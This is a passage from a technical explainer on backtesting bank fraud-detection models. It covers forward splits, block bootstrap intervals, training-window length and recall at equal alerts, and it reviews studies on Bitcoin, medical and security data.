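The size of the error varies widely. On flight delays, *Aeolus* (2025) found that random splitting raised AUROC by 0.057 on average. Roth made a more careful comparison by shuffling the rows but keeping the training sizes the same, because forward tests train their early models on less data, which lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to time. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, shuffling raised the score by 0.023 on average, but only eight of the datasets showed an increase. On card fraud, the difference was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 payments and 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. There was almost no difference on 92 sets of currency prices, which Roth included as a control.

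*Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) found a far larger gap on Bitcoin addresses. It also fixed a second leak, which a forward split doesn't prevent. The inputs for each address summarised its whole history, including transactions after the training window ended. Recomputing the inputs without those later transactions changed them for only 1.45% of training addresses, so the leak was minor in this data, but it would be serious for customers who stay with a bank for years.

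Random splits can also favour the wrong model. In the smart-grid study, the model that made the most use of the order of events had the highest score on shuffled data (0.99) but the largest drop in the forward test (0.12).

A random split is still correct for some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of an analyst whose test transactions come from the same historical pool as the training transactions. If a bank wants to label the remaining payments in an old archive, a forward test would understate how well the model will do.

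### Why 36 results are fewer than they look

The bank can subtract the recall of its three-month model from that of its 12-month model in each of the 36 test months. These differences are better for comparing the models than separate averages because a month that is hard to predict lowers both models' recall. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) compares market forecasts on the same weeks for this reason.

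The 36 differences are still not independent. A wave of fraud from March to June affects four of them. The training windows also overlap. Two 24-month windows that start one month apart share 23 months, and the whole backtest is only long enough for two windows with no months in common.

If the average difference over 36 months is 2 percentage points and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 6, the usual formula gives a standard error of 6/√36 = 1 point and a 95% interval from 0 to 4. But if each difference has a correlation of 0.6 with the next, 0.36 with the one after that, and so on, the 36 months provide only as much information as nine or ten independent months. The standard error is then about 1.9, and the interval runs from −1.8 to 5.8.

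A block bootstrap accounts for the correlation without a formula for it. The bank draws nine blocks of four adjacent months at random, with repeats allowed, joins them into a new series of 36 months and averages it. It does this 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Months within a block stay together, so the new series keep much of the original correlation. Dutta uses this method on 48 weeks of results, with four-week blocks, and joins the end of each record to its beginning. Joining the ends avoids a bias that *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) describes, in which periods near the start or end belong to fewer blocks and so are drawn too rarely.

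If the blocks are too short, the intervals will be too narrow. In the example, four-month blocks would give a standard error of about 1.4 on average, which is better than 1.0 but short of 1.9. Longer blocks keep more of the correlation but leave fewer blocks to draw from. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) sets the average block length to the forecast horizon or the cube root of the number of test periods, whichever is larger. The cube root of 36 is about three, which looks too short for windows that overlap by 23 months. Dutta repeats the analysis with blocks of two, six and eight weeks, and the bank should also try several block lengths.

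If the bank operates in several countries, it can also resample whole countries. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) had 36 results from nine series, with four overlapping test dates each, and based its main test on the average for each series. Results from ordinary cross-validation are not independent either, because its folds (the rounds of training and testing) share training data. Roth found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time.

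### Which past months should count

A plain average weights a test month from 2023 the same as last month. If the best window length has changed since 2023, a bank that relies on this average may choose the old one. Last month's result alone is noisy, so the bank must balance noise against outdated data when it decides how many months of test results to use, just as it does when it chooses the training window.

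In 2024, Han and colleagues published an algorithm that chooses how many recent periods to use when estimating a model's error. For every possible k, it averages the model's errors over the last k periods. It estimates the noise in that average from the spread of the errors, and it estimates how much old periods distort the average by comparing it with averages over fewer periods, as the stock-return method in the previous section does. It then picks the k with the smallest sum of the two estimates. Han and colleagues prove that the result is as accurate as the one from the best k, up to constant and logarithmic factors. To compare two models, they apply the algorithm to the difference between the models' errors. To compare more than two, they run a knockout tournament, which takes nine comparisons for ten models.

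The tests used two real datasets, and the choices of training window included 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. One task was to estimate what share of each week's machine-learning preprints concerned deep learning, and the other was to predict apartment prices in Dubai each month. The table gives the error of the selected models (lower is better).

| Past periods used to select | Preprints, excess error (× 0.001) | Dubai prices, squared error |
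|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive method was not the best in either case, but nobody could have known beforehand that a window of 64 periods would work best for preprints and badly for apartments. The experiments were an easier test than a bank faces, because the newest validation cases came from the same week or month as the test cases. A bank's labels arrive late, so its newest usable month is already out of date.

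In *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, Baranovski (2026) keeps every past period and gives it a weight. Each fold trains on h consecutive periods and validates on the next m. Successive folds start one period apart, so a record of T periods gives K = T − h − m + 1 folds. The method scores each candidate configuration by the weighted average of its fold errors, using weights that are fixed in advance and add up to one. It then selects the configuration with the lowest average and retrains it on the newest h periods.

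Baranovski proves upper bounds on the extra error from picking the wrong configuration, first for equal weights and then for any fixed weights. The proofs assume that the data distribution moves along a continuous path and that two periods g apart differ by at most L × g^α, with α no greater than 1. This difference is the largest change in any event's probability between the two periods. The proofs also assume that all observations are independent, errors have an upper limit, and the number of configurations is finite. Finally, they assume that each configuration has a best possible model for any mix of periods, and that fitted models approach it at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of training cases.

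The bound has a drift part, an estimation part and a noise part. Putting more weight on recent folds shrinks the drift part, but the noise part is proportional to √(Σw²), where w are the fold weights, and is smallest when the weights are equal. With 60 months, h = 12 and m = 1, the bank has 48 folds. Compared with equal weights, using only the last fold multiplies the noise part by √48, or almost seven. Baranovski's half-life rule, which halves a fold's weight every h periods, raises it by about 25% and still puts more than half of the weight on the last 12 folds.

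Two applications show when each choice works. In American earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, using the last fold alone switched to education first, while the half-life rule took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the last fold did three to four times worse than the half-life rule. In flight delays from 2010 to 2025, departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months, and other predictors usually led for only a month or two. With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights did best and the last fold did worst, because it kept switching to predictors that led only briefly. The half-life rule was never the worst of the three, but with 250 flights a month its extra error was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate.

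These results suggest a general approach, not an exact procedure. The noise part of the bound alone is about 200 times the extra error that Baranovski observed, and frauds that arrive in bursts violate the independence assumption. The theorems also hold h fixed, so they cover choosing between kinds of model but not between training windows. A bank can weight its monthly window comparisons in the same way, but the theorems' guarantee won't apply.

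### Errors to look for

Some errors show only in the results, but others are visible before training. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for auditing recommendation data, checks whether the training and test periods overlap, whether they share records and how many test targets leak. In one online shopping dataset, a common way of splitting the data made the two periods overlap completely and affected 89% of the test targets.

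| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Random split | Scores fall sharply in a forward test, often most for the most flexible model |
| Inputs computed with later data | Scores fall when the bank recomputes inputs as of each payment's date |
| No gap for labels | Scores fall when the bank adds the gap, and short windows may lose most |
| Threshold set on the test month | Recall, or the share of payments flagged, is almost identical every month |
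| Settings or window picked on test results | The winner's lead shrinks on months nobody has used |
| Different test months for different windows | The ranking changes on the months they have in common |
| A single deployment date | The ranking changes when the date moves by a few months |
| Months treated as independent | The interval widens as the blocks get longer |
| Genuine cases removed from the test set | Precision is far higher than in live use, while recall is about the same |

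The last error is unrelated to time, and *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for testing malware detectors, treats it as a separate bias. In the July example, where the bank flags 400 frauds and 400 genuine payments, removing nine in ten genuine payments at random from the test data would raise precision from 50% to about 91% without changing the model.

Overlap between training and test data is sometimes legitimate. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how far posts and papers spread, keeps the same items on both sides of its forward split by design, because an item can stay active from one period to the next. Bank customers also stay active across periods, so their earlier payments belong in the training data as long as the bank would have had them, with their labels, on the deployment date.

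## How recall changes with a shorter window

A short training window can lower recall because it contains few frauds, because it lacks some kinds of fraud altogether, or because it leads the bank to set its decision threshold in unusually quiet months. A concept shift can outweigh these effects and make the short window better.

### Too few frauds to learn from

Recall depends only on which frauds score above the threshold, whereas the squared-error formula treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Suppose that 2% of the payments in a group are fraudulent, and that the bank flags every group that scores above 1%. A three-month window contains 100 payments from the group, so at least two must be fraudulent for the group to score above 1%. By chance, there will be one or none about 40% of the time, and the model will then miss every later fraud in the group. A twelve-month window contains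 400 payments from the group, so at least five must be fraudulent, and there will be fewer than five only about 10% of the time.

Small samples also push some groups with little fraud over the threshold. A group with a true fraud rate of 0.5% scores above 1% about 9% of the time with 100 payments and about 5% of the time with 400. The short window therefore causes the bank to miss more frauds and to waste more investigations.

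A bank can have many payments but too few frauds to train on. At the official European fraud rate of 0.015%, a bank with 100,000 payments a month has 15 frauds a month, or 45 in three months. If one kind of fraud consistently makes up 2% of the total, there is a 40% chance that three months of data contain no examples of it, compared with less than 3% for a full year, which has 180 frauds.

### An illustration: frauds that come and go

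Other kinds of fraud are absent for months at a time, so a short window can miss them no matter how many customers the bank has. In an invented example, 60% of a bank's frauds are of a type that is always present, 30% are of types that each return every 6 months on average, and 10% are of types that each return every 24 months on average. The model catches 90% of frauds whose type occurred in its training window. It catches 20% of the others, because some of them happen to resemble frauds it was trained on.

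Suppose also that returns follow a Poisson process, which means that a type is equally likely to return at any moment, however long ago it last appeared. The chance that a type with an average interval of T months occurs at least once in a window of W months is then 1 − e^(−W/T), and the expected recall for that type is

0.2 + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−W/T))

For a three-month window and a type that returns every 6 months, the chance is 39% and the expected recall is 48%. For a type that returns every 24 months, the expected recall is 28%. Overall recall is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.71.

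| Window (months) | Recall, 6-month types | Recall, 24-month types | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 23% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 48% | 28% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 64% | 35% | 0.77 |
| 12 | 81% | 48% | 0.83 |
| 24 | 89% | 64% | 0.87 |
| 36 | 90% | 74% | 0.88 |

Lengthening the training window from 3 months to 12 raises recall by 12 percentage points, and lengthening it from 12 to 36 adds only about 5 more. About half of those 5 points come from the 24-month types, which make up only a tenth of the frauds.

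The loss in recall can vary widely from month to month, which these averages don't show. Suppose the rarest 10% of frauds all belong to one type, which appears for about a month at a time. In that month, it produces more than twice as many frauds as the bank sees in an average month. If a model's three-month training window doesn't include the type's last appearance, its recall would be about 76% in ordinary months and about 35% in the month when the type returns. A 36-month backtest could miss the problem, since there is a 22% chance that the type never appears in that time.

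The Poisson assumption overstates the advantage of long windows when a type that has just appeared is likely to reappear within days, as often happens with network attacks. Even a short window will then usually contain an example of that type.

### When concept shift reverses the order

Now suppose that the ever-present type of fraud changed three months ago, so that its frauds look like payments that used to be genuine. An example is payments made by manipulated customers who pass the authentication check. A longer window contains many older payments that look like this and are labelled genuine, and they lower the fraud score the model gives these frauds.

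Suppose for simplicity that the model's recall for the main type rises linearly from 20% when none of the window comes from after the change to 90% when all of it does. The three-month window falls entirely after the change, so its overall recall is still 0.71. Only a quarter of the 12-month window does, so its recall for the main type is 37.5% and its overall recall drops from 0.83 to 0.51. The 36-month window does slightly worse, at 0.50.

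A year after the change, the three-month window has lost its advantage. The 12-month window now also contains only data from after the change, and its overall recall is 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the three-month window and 0.60 for the 36-month window. A longer window had always given better recall on the recurring types, but at first that gain was too small to make up for missing so much of the main type.

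### A threshold from quiet months

A model can also miss frauds because the bank set its threshold at a time when fraud was rare. The likelihood ratio of a payment is how many times more common its inputs are among frauds than among genuine payments. It converts the base rate into a probability for that payment:

odds of fraud = likelihood ratio × base-rate odds

Suppose the bank flags payments with an estimated fraud probability above 10% (odds of 1 to 9). If 0.5% of the payments in the training window are fraudulent (odds of 1 to 199), a payment needs a likelihood ratio above 22 to be flagged. If the window covers a quarter with less fraud, at a base rate of 0.25%, the payment needs a ratio above 44. When fraud returns to 0.5% after deployment, the model trained on that quarter still requires evidence twice as strong as it should.

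How much this lowers recall depends on how far apart frauds and genuine payments are. Suppose a single number summarises the evidence in each payment. It follows one bell curve for genuine payments and another for frauds, centred three standard deviations higher. In a month with 100,000 payments and 500 frauds, the two models would perform as follows.

| Training window | Frauds caught | Alerts | Recall | Precision |
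|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve ordinary months | 340 | 904 | 68% | 38% |
| Three quiet months | 297 | 581 | 59% | 51% |

A window of three busy months would instead raise recall and produce more alerts. A longer window averages over quiet and busy months, so its threshold is steadier. But the threshold also takes longer to reflect a permanent change in the base rate.

### Recall at equal alerts

Both models rank the payments in the same order, and the quiet-quarter model's recall is nine points lower only because its threshold flags fewer of them. If the bank lowers that threshold until the model also flags 904 payments, it will catch the same 340 frauds. Comparing each model at its own threshold would lead the bank to reject a short window when it only needed a new threshold.

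A bank should compare windows at an equal number of alerts or at equal precision. Equal alerts are easier to arrange because the bank can take each model's highest-scoring payments, up to the number its staff can check, without needing labels from the test month. Matching precision requires those labels, so a bank can do it in a backtest but not on the day it deploys a model.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, build their evaluation around this limit on staff time. They treat the k riskiest payments of each day as the alerts and measure what share of them are frauds, which they call alert precision. With k fixed, this ranks models in the same order as recall, since

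recall = k × alert precision / number of frauds

and every model faces the same frauds on the same day. They prefer to count cards instead of payments, because an investigator who contacts a customer checks all the card's recent payments. Ten frauds on one card then count as one success. They also adjust for days with fewer than k fraudulent cards, when even a perfect model would have some false alarms.

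A daily limit on alerts caps recall, whatever the training window. Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, scored models by their precision in the top 100 alerts each day. Their data hold about 50 million online payments over 153 days, of which 0.2% were fraudulent. That is roughly 660 frauds a day, so 100 alerts could catch at most about 15% of them. Precision in the top 100 was mostly between 20% and 26%, so the models were well below that limit. Had the 100 alerts already been full of frauds, a longer window could have taught a model to recognise several more kinds of fraud without changing measured recall.

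Comparing the models at the same number of alerts also helps the bank find out why a short window has lower recall. If the gap closes, the threshold caused it. If a gap remains, the bank can compare the short-window model with the random-sample model from step 3 of the backtest, which is trained on the same number of frauds. If the random-sample model does no better, the short window's main weakness is its lack of frauds. If it does better, the older data contains something useful that the recent data lacks. Investigators who record the type of each fraud can then check whether the additional frauds it catches are of types missing from the short window.

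Sometimes one model has both higher recall and fewer alerts, so the bank can see that it is better without any adjustment. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a new detector of product abuse had recall about 35 percentage points higher than existing rules and produced 30% fewer alerts per month. But there were only 28 known cases of abuse, and the 95% interval for the gain in recall ran from 15 to 56 points. Banks can expect differences much smaller than 35 points between two reasonable windows, and 28 frauds would be far too few to detect them.

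### Fixed thresholds on Bitcoin transactions

In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) measured the loss from outdated thresholds using 46,564 Bitcoin transactions that the analytics company Elliptic had labelled as licit or illicit. The transactions came from 49 successive time steps. Overall, 9.8% were illicit, but the share fell from 14.3% in the first ten steps to 5.3% in the last nine.

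The first experiment compared a random split with a forward split, in which models were trained on steps 1 to 34 and tested on steps 35 to 49. It used logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Measure | Logistic, random | Logistic, forward | XGBoost, random | XGBoost, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
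| Precision in the top 1% | 82% | 43% | 100% | 100% |

PR-AUC fell partly because the base rate is lower in the later steps, which lowers the chance level. That accounts for only a few hundredths, and the closure of a dark market during the test period also made those steps harder. The last row shows that the measured deterioration depends heavily on the number of alerts. Investigators who checked only the top 1% of XGBoost's scores would have noticed no deterioration, but they would have missed most of the illicit transactions.

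In their main experiment, Bhatt and Sharma trained a model on a sliding window of the preceding ten steps, chose the threshold with the lowest cost on those steps, and applied both to the next step. A missed illicit transaction cost 10 or 25 times as much as a false alarm. They compared the result with that of the best threshold in hindsight, chosen using the test step's labels. They also chose the threshold on only the last two, three, five or seven steps, leaving the model unchanged. The table gives the average cost per test step for logistic regression.

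| How they chose the threshold | Cost, ratio 10 | Cost, ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten training steps | 202 | 360 |
| Last 2 steps | 222 | 443 |
| Last 3 steps | 198 | 372 |
| Last 5 steps | 197 | 382 |
| Last 7 steps | 202 | 369 |
| Best in hindsight | 134 | 205 |

The threshold chosen on all ten steps of the training window gave a cost 51% above that of the best threshold in hindsight at the lower ratio, and 75% above it at the higher ratio. Choosing the threshold on only the last three or five steps reduced the cost by about 2% at the lower ratio, but at the higher ratio every shorter window increased it. Using only the last two steps increased the cost by 10% at the lower ratio and 23% at the higher. This fits the trade-off between recency and sample size, as two steps contain few illicit transactions and the threshold depends heavily on the few that are hardest to catch.

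Bhatt and Sharma conclude that the main problem is the fixed threshold, not declining accuracy, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. No threshold can beat the best one chosen in hindsight, so there would be a gap between the two even if nothing had changed over time. They stress that the confidence intervals for the gap exclude zero, but intervals for a quantity that can't be negative nearly always do.

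The procedure also chose each threshold on the same cases used to train the model. Models give clearer scores to those cases than to new ones, so the threshold may be wrong for new cases. The recent steps used for recalibration also appear to lie inside the training window, so recalibration would have the same problem. A bank may do better by setting its threshold on a month kept out of training.

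Better ranking helps more than they suggest. They point out that XGBoost cost almost as much as logistic regression on the forward split, 7,521 against 7,579, despite its much higher PR-AUC. That is true at a cost ratio of 25, but at a ratio of 10, XGBoost cost 35% less.

The study does not compare training-window lengths, and it reports costs instead of recall. The average PR-AUC was 0.64 in the sliding-window tests and 0.36 in the forward split. The shorter window may not explain this difference, because the sliding-window tests also covered many earlier steps and always used a model trained up to the step before. There were 48 test steps, but only 39 of the 49 steps have ten others before them, so the earliest models presumably had fewer than ten steps to train on.

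### Older comparisons of window length

*Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (Soldo, Le and Markopoulou, 2009) is the closest to a direct test of how recall changes with window length. It used logs from October 2008, shared by about 600 networks through the public repository DShield, to predict which internet addresses would attack a network the next day. The method gave each network a list of likely attackers, based on which addresses had recently attacked it and which had attacked similar networks. Listed addresses that did attack were counted as hits.

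The lists had a fixed length, so more hits on the same days meant higher recall at an equal number of alerts. Hits rose as the training window grew to five or six days. Adding more days beyond that reduced hits, even though the method already gave older days less weight in each attacker's history. Such a short window was enough because, among blocks of neighbouring addresses that attacked more than once, 90% of repeat attacks came within five days. These attacks were much more clustered than the Poisson returns in the illustration, in which a type that struck yesterday is no more likely to strike today.

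The same study contains an extreme case of frauds missing from the window. Its method works from past logs, so it can't predict an attacker that no network has ever reported, and its recall for unseen attackers is zero rather than 20%. Soldo and colleagues also report hits as a share of the predictable attackers, meaning those that appeared in the training window. That is a fair way to compare methods trained on the same window, but it would mislead in a comparison of windows, because a longer window makes more attackers predictable and the share can fall even as hits rise.

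It is uncertain how far the five-day peak generalises, because each point on the curve averages only seven consecutive days and the window was chosen on data from the month used for evaluation. The paper reports similar results for five other months of 2008, but does not say this specifically about the window.

Shortening the window made much less difference in security-event prediction. In *TIRESIAS*, Shen, Mariconti and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which of 4,495 types of security event a computer would record next. They compared five models, each trained on a single day, with one trained on a whole week, and tested all six on the following ten days in November 2017. They reported a 0.3% advantage for the model trained on a week. Their published daily results average 0.811 for that model and 0.804 for the single-day models, a larger but still small difference of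 0.7 percentage points.

The week-long model's advantage was concentrated on a few days. On 16 November, when every model did unusually badly, it scored 0.783 and the one-day models averaged 0.749. From 13 to 15 November it was slightly behind them. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a longer window handles unusual attacks better because its training data includes more of them. That agrees with the illustration, but one or two days are weak evidence, and the week-long model was never ahead on test days from December to February.

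The reported precision scores are also recall scores. The network predicts exactly one event each time, so a wrong prediction is both a false alarm for the predicted event and a miss for the event that occurred, and the total numbers of false alarms and misses are always equal. Both scores are therefore the share of correct predictions, which common events dominate. Recall for rare attacks could have changed a great deal between the one-day and one-week windows without changing the overall score. The amount of data also made short windows look good. One day supplied about 131 million events from 740,000 machines, so the common types hardly lacked examples.

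In a study of internet censorship, one month of training data was enough for one model, while a longer window lowered recall for another. Calle, Savitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Automated DNS Tampering Detection Using Machine Learning*, tried to detect tampering with DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Their training windows covered between one and 24 months, all ending in December 2023.

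XGBoost performed best, or close to its best, with one month of data. The share of tampering it missed varied by no more than about five percentage points across all the windows. The other model, an isolation forest, trains only on normal records and flags whatever differs from them. It missed the least tampering, 11.9%, with two months of data. As the window grew beyond two months, it missed more tampering and raised fewer false alarms.

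This is what one would expect if a longer window simply widened the range of records that the isolation forest treats as normal. It would then flag fewer records of every kind, much as it would with a higher threshold. Calle and colleagues did not compare windows at an equal number of alerts, so we can't tell from their results whether the longer windows made the ranking worse. They also report that accuracy fell as months were added, which is hard to reconcile with fewer false alarms. Nearly all the records were normal, so fewer false alarms should have raised accuracy.

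Two more things limit what the one-month result shows. The data end in the same month as the training windows, so the model could not be tested on a later period. The labels also came from a monitoring project's rules for recognising tampering. XGBoost had to learn those rules, and a month of examples may be enough for that even if censors change their methods often.

### What recent studies measure

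That leaves one comparison of window lengths at a fixed number of alerts, and it used a single week of network attacks from 2008. The hospital study described earlier tested windows of 1 to 24 months on data from a later period, but it compared them by AUROC and PR-AUC rather than by recall at a fixed number of alerts. The studies from 2025 and 2026 address closely related questions but do not answer this one.

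*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on a cybersecurity task with the same number of expert-labelled examples, drawn either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone. The recent examples gave higher accuracy the following year in every year and at every budget tested, by 2.63 percentage points on average. When labels are expensive and the budget is fixed, a shorter window therefore avoids its main disadvantage, which is having fewer examples. A bank gets fraud labels from customer reports anyway, so dropping old payments does leave it with fewer examples. The result is also for accuracy, not recall.

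In card fraud and similar data, the most recent or best-matched period is not always the best one to train on. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained fraud detectors on different periods and tested them on four successive later windows. In two of the four, the model trained on the matching window had a lower F1, which combines precision and recall, than a model trained on another period. The model trained on the last window had the highest PR-AUC on all four, including the three before it. The paper suggests that the last window contained a broader range of frauds. If so, what a window contains can matter more than its date, as in the illustration with recurring types. But a bank can't train on future data, so a model's success on windows earlier than its training data doesn't show which window the bank should have chosen at the time.

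The result of comparing windows at a single deployment date can depend on luck, for instance if a rare type of fraud happened to return just before that date. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) describes a similar effect in malware detection, which it calls "temporal luck". It trained detectors of malicious Android apps on different years between 2014 and 2017, and how F1 changed over time depended on the training year, even for the same type of model and the same dataset.

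## How a model performs in periods after its training

If a bank tests its models at only one deployment date, it can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model's age, its training period or the test period. The bank can separate these effects with a table that shows results for each combination of training period and test period.

### The table of training and test periods

To build the table, the bank trains a model at the end of each period and keeps every model. It tests each one on the last period of its training window and on every later period. Each row is one model, and each column is one test period. The figures are invented and show recall in percent, with the same number of alerts in every cell.

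| Training data end in | Test 2021 | Test 2022 | Test 2023 | Test 2024 | Test 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 76 | 61 | 68 | 48 |
| 2022 | | 80 | 65 | 72 | 51 |
| 2023 | | | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| 2024 | | | | 80 | 57 |
| 2025 | | | | | 80 |

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call this a temporal drift matrix. They also fill in the cells left blank here to check whether a model trained on all history still works on earlier periods.

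The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, gives results on payments that the bank set aside from the last year of each training window. No bank could get these results in live use, because a year's labels are complete only after the year is over. But the diagonal shows how hard each year was for an up-to-date model.

In the first row, recall goes from 80% to 76%, 61%, 68% and 48%. The model seems to recover in 2024, although it has not changed, because the frauds in 2023 were harder to catch. Every model did badly that year, even the one trained on 2023 data. In 2025 the older models' recall fell sharply again, but the newest model reached 80%. That year's frauds were no harder for an up-to-date model to catch, so the older models probably did worse because of a concept shift or the loss of an input they relied on.

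To correct for some test years being harder than others, the bank can divide each cell by the diagonal cell in its column, as Iovine and colleagues did for a model that classifies satellite images. For the 2021 model this gives 95%, 90%, 85% and 60%, a loss of five points a year followed by a drop of 25 points. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 100%, which hides cases where an older model beats a newer one. The diagonal scores can also be too high, because payments set aside at random leak information from their own period. This makes the older models look worse than they are.

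Iovine and colleagues also define a stability horizon, the longest time after training at which a model still reaches a chosen share of the up-to-date model's accuracy. If the bank applies this to recall and chooses 80%, the horizon is three years for the 2021 model, two for the 2022 model, one for the 2023 model and zero for the 2024 model. All four models age at the same rate, and their horizons differ only because the bank trained them different numbers of years before the 2025 break. The horizon also doesn't reflect temporary dips, because a model that falls below the chosen share and later recovers keeps the longer horizon.

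*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) reports a drop in performance shared by all the models it tested, with the largest errors in 2020 and smaller ones in 2021 and 2022. GraphCast was trained on data up to 2017, so ageing alone would not explain why it improved after 2020. Relative to HRES, a conventional physics-based forecast, the errors of GraphCast and a second machine-learning model did not differ significantly between their training years and later years. When training a new model for every period would take too much compute, comparison with a fixed forecast such as HRES can stand in for comparison with newly trained models.

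### Sliding windows and all-history training in medical data

The most complete set of such tables comes from medicine. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) used their EMDOT framework on eight prediction tasks from six data sources. At each simulated deployment date, they trained one model on a sliding window of the last four periods, one on all past data, and one on a random sample of all past data the same size as the window's training set. A period was a month in the COVID-19 data and a year in the other data.

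Each model was tested on held-out cases from its latest training period and on all cases from every later period, and scored by AUROC. The comparison of training windows used logistic regression, except for the X-rays, which needed a neural network.

| Task | Cases | Dates | Sliding window compared with all history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, five-year survival | 462,023 | 1975–2013 | Similar when fresh, clearly worse at ages of 8 to 22 years |
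| Lung cancer, five-year survival | 457,695 | 1975–2013 | Similar when fresh, clearly worse at ages of 8 to 22 years |
| Colon cancer, five-year survival | 254,112 | 1975–2013 | Little difference |
| COVID-19 patients in US hospitals, death | 941,140 | March 2020–May 2022 | Better at every age |
| COVID-19 patients in southwestern Pennsylvania, death within 90 days | 35,293 | March 2020–February 2022 | Worse |
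| Intensive care, death in the unit | 53,050 | 2009–2020 | Similar or slightly better when fresh, then worse |
| Liver transplant candidates, death within 180 days | 143,709 | 2005–2017 | Similar or slightly better when fresh, then worse |
| Chest X-rays, 14 diagnostic labels | 376,204 | 2010–2018 | Similar or slightly better when fresh, then worse |

The random sample of all history helps to explain these differences. In the Pennsylvania, intensive-care, liver and X-ray data, it did about as well as the sliding window and worse than the full history. The full history's advantage there therefore came from having more cases. For breast and lung cancer, the random sample beat the sliding window at ages of 8 to 22 years with the same number of cases, so the wider range of dates must have helped. In the national COVID-19 data, the random sample did as well as the full history, so more cases from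 the same mix of months added nothing. The sliding window beat both, which shows that recent cases were more useful than old ones.

The two COVID-19 datasets cover nearly the same months, but a short training window works better for the national data and a long one for the Pennsylvania data. The national data average about 7,100 deaths a month, so a four-month window holds about 28,000. The Pennsylvania data average 63 a month, or about 250 in four months, and only half of those were used for training. The Pennsylvania models also needed weights for many laboratory results, diagnoses and medications, whereas the national data had the fewest inputs of all the datasets. This is the trade-off in the squared-error formula, where the best window is shorter when there are more cases.

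Results at the greatest model ages are of little use for comparing sliding-window training with training on all history, because only the earliest models can reach those ages. The cancer data end in 2013, so a 30-year-old model must have training data that end in 1983 or earlier. By then, "all history" covered at most nine years, and the sliding window covered four of them. Zhou and colleagues grey out the ages at which the two training sets overlap this much.

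A more serious problem affects the cancer results for the newest models. The outcome is survival five years after diagnosis, but EMDOT makes patients available for training in the year of their diagnosis. A hospital training a model at the end of 1995 would know the outcomes only of patients diagnosed up to 1990, so its newest training data would already be about five years old when the model was first used. For breast and lung cancer, the finding that a sliding window does as well soon after its training data ends is therefore of little practical use, since it starts to fall clearly behind just a few years later.

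### Lung-cancer codes that came and went

The lung-cancer data show how training on a short window can make a model depend on an input that later disappears. In 1983 the cancer registries introduced four-digit codes for the extent of a patient's disease, and AUROC jumped. By 1988 they had replaced these with ten-digit codes, and AUROC jumped again and stayed high until 2003, when those codes disappeared from the records.

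The first four-year window with no data from before 1988 covered 1988 to 1991. Sliding-window models trained on that window or later ones had a large drop in performance in 2003. All-history models trained after 1988 did not have this drop, and neither did models trained on the size-matched samples, so the number of cases was not the main reason for it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the all-history models could fall back on inputs that predated the ten-digit codes. This is plausible because logistic regression gives each input a single weight for all patients. If nearly every training case has a ten-digit code, the model can give small weights to other inputs that carry some of the same information, such as tumour type, but those inputs need larger weights if many cases lack the code, because the model has to predict those cases without it. EMDOT also treats a missing value in a categorical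 input as a separate category, so the all-history model could learn how to score a patient whose code was blank. In an all-history window ending in 2002, 13 of the 28 years predate the ten-digit codes.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by blanking out the codes in a share of the recent training cases and checking whether the sliding-window models then maintained their performance in 2003.

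A change in record-keeping was enough to cause all of this, without any change in the disease. A bank faces the same danger if a supplier stops providing a device identifier that its fraud model uses. Payments from before the identifier existed would help the model cope, but only if the bank still collects the inputs that helped detect fraud then. The long window also helped in the cancer data because records after 2003 resembled those from before 1988 in one important respect. A long window would not protect a model against a change with no precedent in its training data.

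### When simple models overtake complex ones

Zhou and colleagues also compared logistic regression with boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and neural networks, which are both more flexible. With a random split of the lung-cancer data, the neural network had the highest AUROC, 0.898, only slightly above logistic regression's 0.894.

That lead did not last in some of the forward tests. For colon and lung cancer, both flexible models led logistic regression for roughly the first four years and then fell behind. In the national COVID-19 data, they fell behind after seven months. Boosted trees stayed ahead at every model age for breast cancer and liver transplants, but logistic regression was the best model from the start in intensive care.

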